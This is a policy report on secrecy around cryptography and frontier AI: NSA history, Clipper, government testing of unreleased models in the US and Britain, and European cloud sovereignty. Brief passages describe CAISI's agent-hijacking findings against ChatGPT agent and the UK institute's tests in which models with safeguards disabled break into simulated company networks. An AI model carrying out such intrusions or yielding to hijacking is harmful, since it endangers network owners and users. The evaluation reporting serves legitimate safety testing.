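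### The voluntary review of 1981

The NSA has sought early access to cryptography research before. In the late 1970s, university researchers began publishing serious work on cryptography, and the agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, worried that foreign governments would learn from it how to protect their messages. At his urging, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a study group. In February 1981, the group recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could suggest changes or ask an author to hold a paper back, and the author could refuse.

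George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented. The government had earlier imposed a secrecy order on one of his patent applications, then withdrawn the order after protests. He thought that restraints would harm research without doing much for security. Some authors submitted papers to the NSA, which objected to few of them, and the practice faded as the field grew and spread abroad.

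Researchers accepted the scheme because its terms were public and they kept the final decision. The NSA saw finished papers and had no say over what researchers studied. In 2026 it reportedly asked companies to stop a line of research, and the public learned of this from leaks. The companies were also less free to refuse than a tenured professor, since the government buys their products and had already used an export directive to make Anthropic disable two models.

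The US government has also tried to restrict foreigners' discoveries. In 1987 the Patent Office, acting for the US Army, imposed a secrecy order on an invention by Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, researchers at an Israeli institute. Their method let people prove their identity without revealing any secret. They had already presented it at conferences, and the order would have forbidden them to discuss their published work. Officials withdrew the order after protests, reportedly with help from the NSA.

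### Clipper and the export controls of the 1990s

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, the telephone encryption device that RSA Security campaigned against. It used a strong cipher, but each chip had its own key, and two government bodies would each hold half of that key. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing the call's key in a form that officials could unlock with the two halves of the chip's key. The receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a check.

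That check was only 16 bits long, so one random block in 65,536 would pass. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could keep trying random blocks until one worked, which took about 40 minutes on average. The user could then use the government's strong cipher without giving the government access. Companies and the public already disliked the idea, few people bought the devices, and the administration abandoned it.

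Export controls lasted longer. American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and for years companies could freely export only programs with keys of about 40 bits, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used his institute's computers to break one such key from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days. Foreign companies sold stronger products, and American programmers printed source code in books, which the rules did not restrict, so that people abroad could scan it. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his code, and judges ruled that it was protected speech. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000. Some of the weak export methods stayed in software for another fifteen years, until researchers showed in 2015 that attackers could make modern browsers use them.

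Castro sees the proposed rules as part of the same history, and they might be the tightest American controls on cryptography since the 1990s. The comparison isn't exact, because the government was then trying to stop people from obtaining a defence that fitted on a floppy disk, and it now wants to contain an attack that so far seems to need unreleased models and a great deal of computing power. Only a few companies have those, so the NSA can quickly ask all of them to pause their research. Temporary secrecy is therefore more feasible than it was in 1993, but only until other countries' models catch up.

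The court rulings are more directly relevant. US law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, but has no such rule for mathematics. A company that published a new cryptographic attack without using classified information could argue that the Constitution protected the publication. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill may never make that argument in court.

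### Allies, browsers and bitcoin

The NSA told the British government about the discovery, and it responded much as the US government had, confirming that the problem was real and saying that it posed no immediate threat. Britain is a close intelligence partner of the United States, so it had less reason than most countries to be suspicious. Ministries in countries without such a partnership had to rely on two vague notices from an agency that might be intercepting their communications.

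It could still act on them without trusting the NSA, because cryptographers outside the agency designed ML-KEM, the main replacement. China now has another reason to prefer its own algorithms.

Companies mostly trusted what the NSA said. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the guidance on the day it appeared, and Google and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, sped up their migrations. Some of these companies had received private briefings, so their support was better informed than an ordinary customer's.

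Investors who had not been briefed reacted more sharply. Bitcoin lost more than 20% of its value and Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, about 15%, according to Wheatley. Bitcoin's owners use signatures based on a 256-bit elliptic curve to prove their right to spend coins, so anyone who could work out a private key from the matching public key could take the coins. The oldest wallets are the most exposed because their public keys are visible to everyone. On 3 December, hours after the warning, the owners of four wallets that had been inactive since bitcoin's first year moved 50 coins each to newer kinds of address. They evidently believed the NSA's warning, though they may well have distrusted its motives.

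## Intelligence agencies as testers of unreleased models

Governments test AI models before release, and labs cite these tests when they describe a model's safety. In the United States and Britain, intelligence agencies now take part in the testing or work closely with the testers.

### What a clean result is worth

An agency that breaks into foreign networks should be good at judging whether a model could do the same. But outsiders can learn little from its tests unless they hear about the bad results as well as the good ones.

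A secret tester can catch more flawed models than a civilian one and still tell the public less about which models are flawed. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 new models, 300 have a serious flaw. A civilian tester catches 80% of the flawed models and publishes every finding. It misses 60, so a model with a clean report has a 60 in 760 chance of being flawed, or about 8%. A secret tester catches 90% but publishes only half its findings. It misses 30 flawed models and withholds its findings on another 135, so a model with no publicly known problem has a 165 in 865 chance of being flawed, or about 19%.

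This assumes that nobody fixes the flaws. If the labs fix everything the testers find, 30 of the thousand models are still flawed after secret testing, compared with 60 after civilian testing. Secret testing can therefore make models safer while giving outsiders less reason to believe they are safe.

### CAISI and the NSA

CAISI, part of NIST, is the civilian tester in the United States. Its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and both labs later renegotiated them to suit CAISI's new instructions, according to PYMNTS. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. All five companies joined voluntarily.

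OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI's tests had found two new security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web. Combined with a trick for hijacking the agent, the flaws let an attacker take control about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

CAISI has little money or influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding this year at about $15 million. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's new model days before the government forced the company to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, but its findings apparently had little effect on that decision. CAISI also stopped publishing reports that month. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that this was a pause while the government put President Trump's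 June order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

That order lets the NSA's director decide which models it covers, using a classified benchmark of their hacking ability. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that a developer "can't see or contest" this benchmark, Breaking Defense reported. The order says officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and it gives nobody rights to enforce in court. It does not mention the AI Security Center, which the NSA opened in 2023, when Paul Nakasone was its director, mainly to protect AI systems from theft and tampering.

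The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that falls below the threshold might still deceive its users or help someone make a biological weapon, so a lab could not fairly present the result as a general assessment of safety.

In August the White House finished the voluntary framework under which labs submit their models, but decided not to publish it. The order requires officials to classify the benchmark but not the framework. An official argued in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the government need not share everything unclassified with the public. Officials reviewed the framework with selected companies and reportedly encouraged them to submit models close to release instead of early versions. Companies that were not invited did not learn its contents, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

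### The models the administration reportedly rejected

VandeHei wrote on 6 December that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the NSA's closer scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the government has been using a power of approval that the June order disclaims.

He did not name a model, a date or a source for the claim. He attributed the rejections to the administration, not specifically to the NSA, and did not explain what legal power the administration had used. A lab might have agreed to withdraw a model, or officials might have threatened the lab with another law, such as export controls.

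The claim may also refer partly to cases that were already public. The government made Anthropic disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Those three models could count as "several". If the claim refers to them, the article adds little new about vetoes, though its account of the NSA's scrutiny would still be new. The word "rejected" suggests something more, because none of the three stayed off the market permanently.

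The NSA has denied that it was slowing technology down, but it could truthfully say so even if it had advised the White House to hold back a particular model. Although NSA testing is well established, it is still unclear whether any models have been secretly rejected.

### An intelligence chief and outside auditors

On 29 September President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to four layers of control, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor assesses the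 controls, and a committee of independent directors receives everyone's reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

The auditors could make safety claims more believable without involving an intelligence agency. They would also look at alignment, which the NSA's benchmark doesn't cover. But a company hires its own auditor, who may want to be hired again, and Mascellino mentions no requirement to publish the findings. Reuters also reported on 3 December that the companies were to hire auditors by the end of the month, while the minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they know what to measure the companies against.

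Five days after the signing, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. The other members named in Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, who negotiated the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI. Michael now helps oversee companies he has dealt with as a customer and, in Anthropic's case, as an opponent in court.

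VandeHei thinks that the NSA's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton. Another possible explanation is Clayton's earlier career. He is a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices company accounts, and the accord relies on audits and board committees. Gold (2026) wrote in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the task force was focusing on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. An intelligence chief can do that without having spies examine anything, but his position may still make foreign customers uneasy.

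### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry. Britain founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crime. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, so its tests can't support a lab's claims about either.

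SC Media UK reported that the AI Security Institute would also work with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the Home Office and the defence ministry's science laboratory. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, welcomed a "deepening partnership with the national security community". In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, expressed disappointment at an apparent turn from safety to national security. In *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute interpreted the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government wanted to use frontier AI for defence.

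The institute had links to intelligence agencies before it took its current name. In 2023, the director of GCHQ was on the advisory board of its predecessor. The ties have since grown closer. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025.

The institute depends on the labs as well as on the security agencies. It has no legal power to demand a model, so a company that disliked its findings could stop cooperating. The ministry also wants to use the products its institute tests. DSIT (2025) announced the new name alongside an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in British public services. American civilian testers have comparable ties. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety in July, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and joined the board of its foundation in September.

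### A result that outsiders can examine

The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) shows how much a security-minded tester can still disclose. The two OpenAI models had to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was the hardest the institute had built. The institute had not planted a way in, and both models did original security research to get through the network. They succeeded without human help in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded.

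The institute also gave reasons to discount the result. It had switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would find the attack harder to reproduce. Nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. The test is evidence that the models are very capable hackers, but not that they could defeat a well-guarded bank.

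The number of runs also matters. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a smaller, weakly defended network belonging to the institute, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 7% to 65%. Outsiders can calculate this range only because the institute published both the number of successes and the number of attempts. The phrase "every completed run" also needs careful reading, since a run that stopped early might have failed if it had continued.

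A finding that models are very good at hacking can partly benefit a lab. It supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of the models' cyber risk, but it also advertises what they can do. Failed safeguards are more embarrassing, and the British institute has a good record of finding them. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that CAISI found.

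### How the two arrangements compare

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | NSA benchmark and threshold are secret; White House framework unpublished | Institute publishes its testing software and describes many tests |
| Unfavourable results | CAISI criticised Chinese models publicly; officials reportedly paused its reports in June 2026 | Institute publishes results for named American models |
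| Power to delay a release | None under the June order, but officials have used requests and export controls | None |
| Who sees the full evidence | Cleared officials, and developers "as appropriate" | Institute and developer, and probably partner agencies |

The British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, which explains some of the difference. It can also be more open because the lab still chooses whether to release a model, even if the institute publishes an alarming result. An American official who can stop a release has to worry that a published test will be used as evidence in a dispute over the decision.

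Working with GCHQ still limits how open the British institute can be. The Freedom of Information Act lets people request documents from the ministry, but it exempts anything supplied by GCHQ or relating to it. As the institute works more closely with the agency, more of its records will fall under that exemption. Still, bodies with intelligence links can publish frank criticism. The NCSC's chief executive chaired the board that oversaw Huawei's evaluation centre, and that board severely criticised the company in public year after year.

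The American record is least useful for judging American labs. In his June letter, Senator Budd praised CAISI for exposing weaknesses in DeepSeek's models and asked that it be allowed to keep publishing where possible. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek help a company decide whether to use a Chinese model, but not whether to believe OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The argument for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep some of this evidence secret. A full account of how a model broke into a network would help people who want to do the same. A public benchmark also loses its value if labs train their models on its questions, deliberately or by accident.

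The NSA has classified knowledge of which attacks foreign agencies can already carry out, so it can judge whether a model would give them something new. But explaining that judgement would reveal what it knows about them. Transformer credits CAISI with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, so VandeHei goes too far in calling the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models for dangerous behaviour. Still, CAISI is small and can't match the NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers. Budd also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI.

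### What a hidden veto does to praise and blame

A secret government veto over model releases makes it harder to trust careful labs, and it also helps careless labs deflect criticism by pointing to the government. If a lab postpones a model and says its own tests raised concerns, people may give it credit for keeping its safety commitments. The lab deserves less credit if the NSA demanded the delay, but nobody outside can find out whether it did. Another lab might release a model that critics call reckless. Even if the government had examined the model for a month and found nothing alarming, the lab might be unable to publish the evidence in its own defence.

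On 9 September a coalition of 28 groups asked President Trump to publish the framework, including its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The signatories ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. ARI (2026), which led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, accepted that officials might withhold some parts for national security. The coalition argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would put smaller labs at a disadvantage.

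Their compromise is sensible. Officials could publish how many models they examined, how many releases they asked labs to delay and for how long, without revealing how any attack works. These figures would show whether the reported rejections were rare or routine, though they would not prove that the decisions were right. Publishing them is more important because policy has been erratic. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's contradictory impulses and susceptibility to outside interests have undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI. People who doubt officials' judgement have little reason to be reassured merely by knowing that those officials are making decisions in secret.

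### When the tester wants the capability

Unlike a civilian safety tester, an intelligence agency has a use for a model that can break into a foreign ministry's network. The NSA is experimenting with Mythos, partly to see how well it can find weaknesses in rival states' networks, and a June directive told intelligence and defence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay, according to Defense One.

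Suppose a new model finds an unknown flaw in a widely used router during an NSA test. The agency's defensive staff would want the manufacturer told and the model's safeguards strengthened. Its spies might prefer to keep the flaw secret, obtain a version of the model without safeguards, and delay the public release so that others can't use it to find the same flaw. The agency could also play down a danger so that its staff get a useful model sooner. An outsider who knows the agency has a stake in the result therefore can't tell whether its verdict is more likely to overstate or understate the danger.

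The June order partly addresses the conflict between repairing flaws and keeping them for spying. It makes the government's early access to a covered model subject to "appropriate" limits on use, which could confine the NSA to testing. It also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with the NSA and CISA, to coordinate repairs of software flaws. But the order doesn't require testers to report the flaws they find to the clearinghouse, and the limits on use are presumably in the framework that the White House won't publish. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, has promised that people will check that the agency's use of AI complies with the law. Those checks don't resolve the conflict, because keeping a flaw for spying can be legal.

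Britain's civilian institute has the same problem in a milder form. The NSA's British counterparts have said they have access to Mythos through the institute, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). A lab that gives the institute a model for safety testing may therefore also be giving it to GCHQ. GCHQ may be using the model only to prepare Britain's defences, but a foreign government reading the institute's next report can't tell whether GCHQ also used it for anything else.

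## European governments and American AI suppliers

Britain can test American AI models before relying on them, but most European governments buy American AI and cloud services (computing and storage on a supplier's machines) without access to test the models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of the European cloud market, according to Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who challenged the EU-US data agreement in court.

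A European government might want to leave American AI suppliers because it fears spying or a sudden loss of service, because an alternative is cheaper, or because it wants to help its own industry. European politicians call all of this "sovereignty", but the remedies differ. For example, a ministry that keeps its own encryption keys is better protected against spying, but the US government can still order the supplier to stop serving it.

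### What the CLOUD Act reaches

Europeans who worry about American access to their data usually cite the CLOUD Act, the 2018 law that ended Microsoft's fight over emails stored in Ireland. It applies to companies under American jurisdiction that carry messages or store and process data for the public, which can include a European company with enough business in the United States. Companies covered by the law must hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever the servers are.

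Suppose a US prosecutor investigating bribery wants the emails of an official in Lyon, whose town hall rents space on an American company's servers in Paris. She has to persuade an American judge that the account probably contains evidence of a crime. The judge then issues a warrant to the company, which copies the emails from Paris, and no French judge has to approve. Storing data in Europe therefore doesn't by itself protect it from US warrants, because the law depends on who controls the data.

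The company can argue that the warrant is too broad or that it doesn't control the data. The CLOUD Act also lets it challenge a warrant when the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure would break another country's law, but only if that country has an agreement with Washington under the act, as Britain and Australia do. The EU has no such agreement, so for the official in Lyon, the company would have to rely on comity, an older doctrine under which judges weigh the interests of other states. If it lost, it could face an American order to disclose the emails and a European law against doing so.

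The CLOUD Act is a tool for criminal investigators. An American intelligence agency that wanted a European government's emails would more likely use Section 702, which doesn't require a judge to approve each target. European governments that fear espionage have more reason to worry about Section 702, though the CLOUD Act gets most of the attention.

### Microsoft's answers under oath

On 10 June 2025 (Sénat, *Convocation*, 2025), a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to foreign authorities without French approval. "No, I cannot guarantee it," he replied (Sénat, *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, a summary of the inquiry's report). The question concerned data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, which buys for schools and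 town halls, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*.

Carniaux added that this had never happened. Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU* reports that he and a colleague also promised to challenge American demands. But ActuIA quotes the testimony as "If we are compelled, we provide the data". Any American provider that could read its customers' data would have had to give much the same answer, so the testimony shows what the law can require without showing that Microsoft had helped anyone spy.

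Microsoft was less direct the next time. Latombe chaired a National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependence, which questioned Microsoft, Google and Amazon under oath on 13 May 2026. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, never answered yes or no when pressed repeatedly on whether the company must hand over data once it has lost every appeal. She said that legal and technical obstacles made this practically impossible, and that Microsoft had never disclosed data from a European public administration. She mentioned one case involving a private company in the past three years.

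Amazon's representative said the company had never given the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. Google's representative said his company obeyed judges in every country where it operated. He could give only a range, 0 to 500, for the number of secret demands under FISA, and he said the French staff knew nothing more precise. An executive in Paris can answer honestly without knowing the secret, as most of Crypto AG's staff could.

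The senators' report mentions all four motives. The senators feared that a foreign government could misuse French data or restrict services on which Europe depends. They also wanted public bodies to favour European suppliers in every sector, whether or not anyone was spying. France had chosen Microsoft to host its national health data platform, created in 2019, and documents given to the inquiry suggest that it did so because of price and speed. A French alternative apparently met the security requirements but cost more and would have taken five to eight months longer.

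Microsoft was supposed to host the platform for two years. Six years after the launch, the senators still thought a move to a sovereign host looked distant. Latombe's committee held 45 hearings before examining its report on 8 July 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 47* (2026). Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques* reports the committee's finding that the move had only recently begun and its estimate that public bodies spend about €1.5 billion a year on software from non-European suppliers. A public body can leave these suppliers if it starts early. The gendarmerie, one of France's two national police forces, switched to open-source software in the 2000s, and less than 2% of its workstations still have Microsoft Office.

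### The International Criminal Court leaves Microsoft

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries people for war crimes and other grave offences. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. American companies generally may not provide services to people under such sanctions. That May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

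Microsoft denied cutting off the court. A spokesperson said the company had been in contact with the ICC throughout the process that "resulted in the disconnection" of Khan, the sanctioned official. The denial is compatible with Khan losing his account, since his colleagues could have kept theirs. The statement leaves open who disconnected him. De Bilbao repeated the denial in 2026 and offered to send the committee a note if it wanted to know more.

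In autumn 2025 the International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. heise online's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft*, citing Handelsblatt, attributes the decision to fear of reprisals from President Trump. TechSpot reported Microsoft's reply that nothing prevented it from serving the court now or in the foreseeable future. That assurance was plausible only as long as the United States sanctioned individuals and not the court itself.

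By September 2026 the International Criminal Court had switched to openDesk. It had also found workarounds for banking and health insurance and paid staff months in advance, according to Reuters' *ICC deputy prosecutor says court insulated against US sanctions, FT reports* (2026). By then the United States had sanctioned thirteen of the court's staff, including the deputy prosecutor who described these preparations (ANP's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft*, 2026). On 9 October the United States announced sweeping sanctions on the court itself (AFP's *US sanctions*, 2026). *US sanctions against the ICC* (Anderson, 2026) describes a six-month ultimatum to the court and its supporters.

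The court clearly feared being cut off, and its fear proved justified. In its public explanations, it discussed sanctions and did not mention American spying, lower prices or help for German industry.

Using a European supplier did not always protect the court. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026), an article on a Russian trade site, reports that ProcoliX, a Dutch company that supplied the court with cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts for fear of American sanctions. A Dutch company may need American banks, customers or components, so the US government can put pressure on it without owning or regulating it. Software the court can run on its own machines is safer because it keeps working if the supplier withdraws.

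The sanctions also affect ordinary online accounts. Google's representative confirmed to Latombe that Nicolas Guillou, a sanctioned French judge at the court, could not open a Gmail account even for private use. American AI companies must follow the same sanctions rules.

Other governments have begun to prepare alternatives. The Netherlands is testing a replacement for Microsoft's software, with a first release expected at the end of 2027 (Haslam, 2026, *US sanctions force The Netherlands off Microsoft*). Switzerland is trying openDesk to improve sovereignty and resilience (Kobie, 2026, *Switzerland edges away from Microsoft with OpenDesk trial*). The trial costs $11 million, according to TechSpot's *Switzerland is paying $11 million to stop using Outlook and Teams* (2026), so a quick saving is an unlikely motive. Both governments are still running trials and could return to Microsoft.

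### The Swiss army and Palantir

Palantir, the American data analysis company that In-Q-Tel backed early on, spent years trying to sell its software to Swiss federal agencies. In December 2025 the Swiss magazine Republik and the research collective WAV reported on an internal assessment that the army's staff had written a year earlier. The staff warned that the American government and its intelligence agencies might gain access to sensitive data. They also worried about depending on Palantir's specialists, and advised the army to consider alternatives.

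Fear of spying was therefore an explicit reason. Concern about depending on Palantir's specialists is closer to the fear of being cut off, since an army needs its software most in a crisis, when foreign staff may be unavailable. Protecting Swiss industry is a less likely reason, because Switzerland had no obvious competitor of Palantir's size.

Palantir replied that its customers control their own data, and it went to court in Zurich to make Republik publish its response. The company has a point, because it would have no data to hand over if the army ran the software on a closed network. The army would still have to trust the software and any Palantir employee allowed in to maintain it. The army's staff had identified a possible route for spying but had not found a leak.

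Other European governments have accepted that risk. France's domestic intelligence agency, the DGSI, renewed its Palantir contract for three years in December 2025, although officials had long wanted a French replacement. Earlier that year, NATO bought a Palantir system for military planning and targeting. Spy agencies and armies understand espionage at least as well as parliamentary committees do, so these purchases suggest that some of them think the risk is worth taking or that they can contain it.

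### Choosing an AI model

Public bodies have made similarly mixed choices about AI models. Britain's justice ministry agreed in 2025 to give ChatGPT to about 2,500 staff, and OpenAI began offering business customers data storage in Britain. In Germany, OpenAI and the software company SAP announced a service for public agencies that an SAP subsidiary would run in German data centres on Microsoft technology. Both arrangements address where data are stored, but the German one also changes who operates the service, which matters more than location under the CLOUD Act.

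France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement with Mistral, a Paris AI lab, in January 2026. It gives the forces and several research bodies access to Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. The ministry emphasised control of its data and technological independence, and did not claim that Mistral was cheaper. A large order also helps a French company. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so customers can keep running those without its help.

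In February 2026, the European Parliament turned off built-in AI features on lawmakers' work devices because its technical staff could not guarantee the security of data that those features sent to outside servers. The same objection would apply to a European cloud service, so the decision is poor evidence of distrust towards America in particular.

A buyer's dependence on the United States is determined by who runs a model as well as who made it. Microsoft and Amazon told Latombe's committee that they offer Mistral's models through their own clouds. A town hall that uses Mistral this way has a French model run by an American company, which may have to comply with an American warrant. A German agency that uses OpenAI's model through SAP, a German company, may be better protected against a warrant, but it still depends on an American lab for new versions.

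### What "sovereign" offers change

American companies have responded with services they call sovereign. The table compares several of them, mostly as the companies described them in May 2026.

| Service | Who operates the servers | Who can hold the encryption keys | What still comes from America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's ordinary European cloud | Microsoft | Microsoft or the customer | Ownership, software, updates |
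| Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon, with staff in Europe | Amazon or an outside company such as Thales | Ownership, software, updates |
| S3NS | Thales, a French defence company | S3NS or the customer | Google's software and updates |
| Bleu | The French companies Orange and Capgemini | Bleu or the customer | Microsoft's software and updates |
| Disconnected systems from Microsoft or Google | The customer | The customer | Software and any later updates |

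If a customer holds the only key to its stored data, a warrant served on the provider can be nearly useless. This protection weakens when the provider's computers have to decrypt the data to process it, as they must for an ordinary chatbot. Confidential computing reduces the problem by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the processor that the cloud operator can't inspect. The customer must then trust the chipmaker, which is usually also American.

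Amazon's representative argued that the company can't hand over data it has no technical means of reading. That defence is strong against an ordinary warrant, but weaker against a government that might order the company to change its own software. Customers can't tell in advance whether American courts would allow such an order.

S3NS and Bleu go further by putting a French company in charge. Google has an observer's seat at S3NS but no vote or veto, and Microsoft owns no share in Bleu. S3NS obtained the SecNumCloud qualification in December 2025 after five years of work. France's cyber security agency grants it to cloud services that meet its technical standards and are protected against foreign law. Google's representative accepted that his company could never qualify, because it is American. Bleu was still waiting for the qualification in May 2026.

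These arrangements protect against American warrants much better than against a cut-off of American technology. The Sénat report rejected Bleu as a lasting answer because Microsoft, its American supplier, could withdraw the technology. Bleu's servers would presumably keep running for a while, but without Microsoft's updates they would gradually become less secure.

De Bilbao told Latombe's committee that the risk of a "kill switch", a remote shutdown ordered from America, was extremely low or even nonexistent. She said Microsoft had invested so heavily in Europe that using one would be suicidal, and that the company was not the American government. Those investments give Microsoft a reason not to cut off its customers by choice. But a month after she spoke, Washington ordered Anthropic to disable two of its models, and Anthropic's commercial interests did not prevent it.

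Amazon promises customers of its sovereign cloud twelve months' notice before it ends a service, and Google promises access to its code after an interruption. An American order could override either promise. Disconnected systems offer more protection because no one can switch them off remotely. Google and Microsoft both say their disconnected systems can include AI. But the customer has to run the machines, and the AI model becomes outdated unless the supplier keeps delivering new versions.

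### European purchasing and European states

In October 2025 the European Commission launched a tender worth up to €180 million for sovereign cloud services and scored bidders on eight criteria. Control of the supply chain counted for 20% of the score and protection from foreign law for 10%. According to Google's representative, the Commission selected a consortium that includes S3NS for some of its sensitive work. It was thus willing to buy American technology from a European operator, the compromise the French senators had rejected.

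The Commission has also been working on a Cloud and AI Development Act, intended to expand Europe's computing capacity and set common rules for public cloud purchases. The EU is revising its procurement law as well, and the senators wanted the new version to include a general preference for European suppliers. Such a preference would help European companies even where American ones posed no security risk, so governments that present it purely as a defence against spying are giving only part of the reason.

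European suppliers also have state ties. The French state owns part of Orange and is the largest shareholder in Thales, which controls S3NS. Mistral sells to the French armed forces. Brussels Signal's *International Criminal Court ditches Microsoft Office ‘to remain autonomous’* (2025) notes that the German state wholly owns ZenDiS, which supplies openDesk. Most of these ties are at least as close as those between American labs and Washington.

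European governments can also compel companies to help them. French law lets the intelligence services demand certain data from communications providers, and an EU regulation adopted in 2023 lets authorities in one member state order a cloud provider to produce evidence wherever it is stored. A French ministry that buys from Thales relies on its own government, but a Polish or Brazilian ministry would rely on a foreign one. If that ministry applied the standard Europeans applied to Huawei, it would have to consider what the French government could order Thales to do.

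Anyone can inspect openDesk's code and run it without ZenDiS. That is a better reason to trust it than Germany's ownership of ZenDiS, which doesn't guarantee that the software is safe from spying, since German intelligence once owned half of Crypto AG. Few small public bodies have the staff to inspect and run openDesk well, but they can share the work or hire a company of their choice.

### Trust in the United States and military AI

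Public opinion about America may affect how much of this governments do. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, a thousand each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. On a seven-point scale, respondents rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also rated how far they trusted the United States, China and Russia to behave responsibly in the world.

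Trust in the United States was associated with greater support for military AI only among Americans and Britons. In Britain, each extra point of trust was associated with 0.04 points more support, so a Briton with the highest possible trust would be only about a quarter of a point more supportive than an otherwise similar Briton with the lowest. Among Americans, that difference would be 0.36 points. Believing that AI benefits society had a much stronger association, with 0.45 points more support for each point of belief.

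In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive of military AI. Trust in the United States made no clear difference in those countries or in France. Jungherr and colleagues estimated 27 such relationships and had not planned this breakdown by country and power before collecting the data, so a few could have appeared by chance.

The survey also asked about military AI in general, not about who should supply it. A German might want her army to use AI because she fears Russia, and want a European company to supply it because she distrusts Washington. The survey would record only her support for military AI and her low trust in the United States. The interviews took place before the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic and before the June order that disabled its models, either of which could have changed how Europeans see American suppliers.
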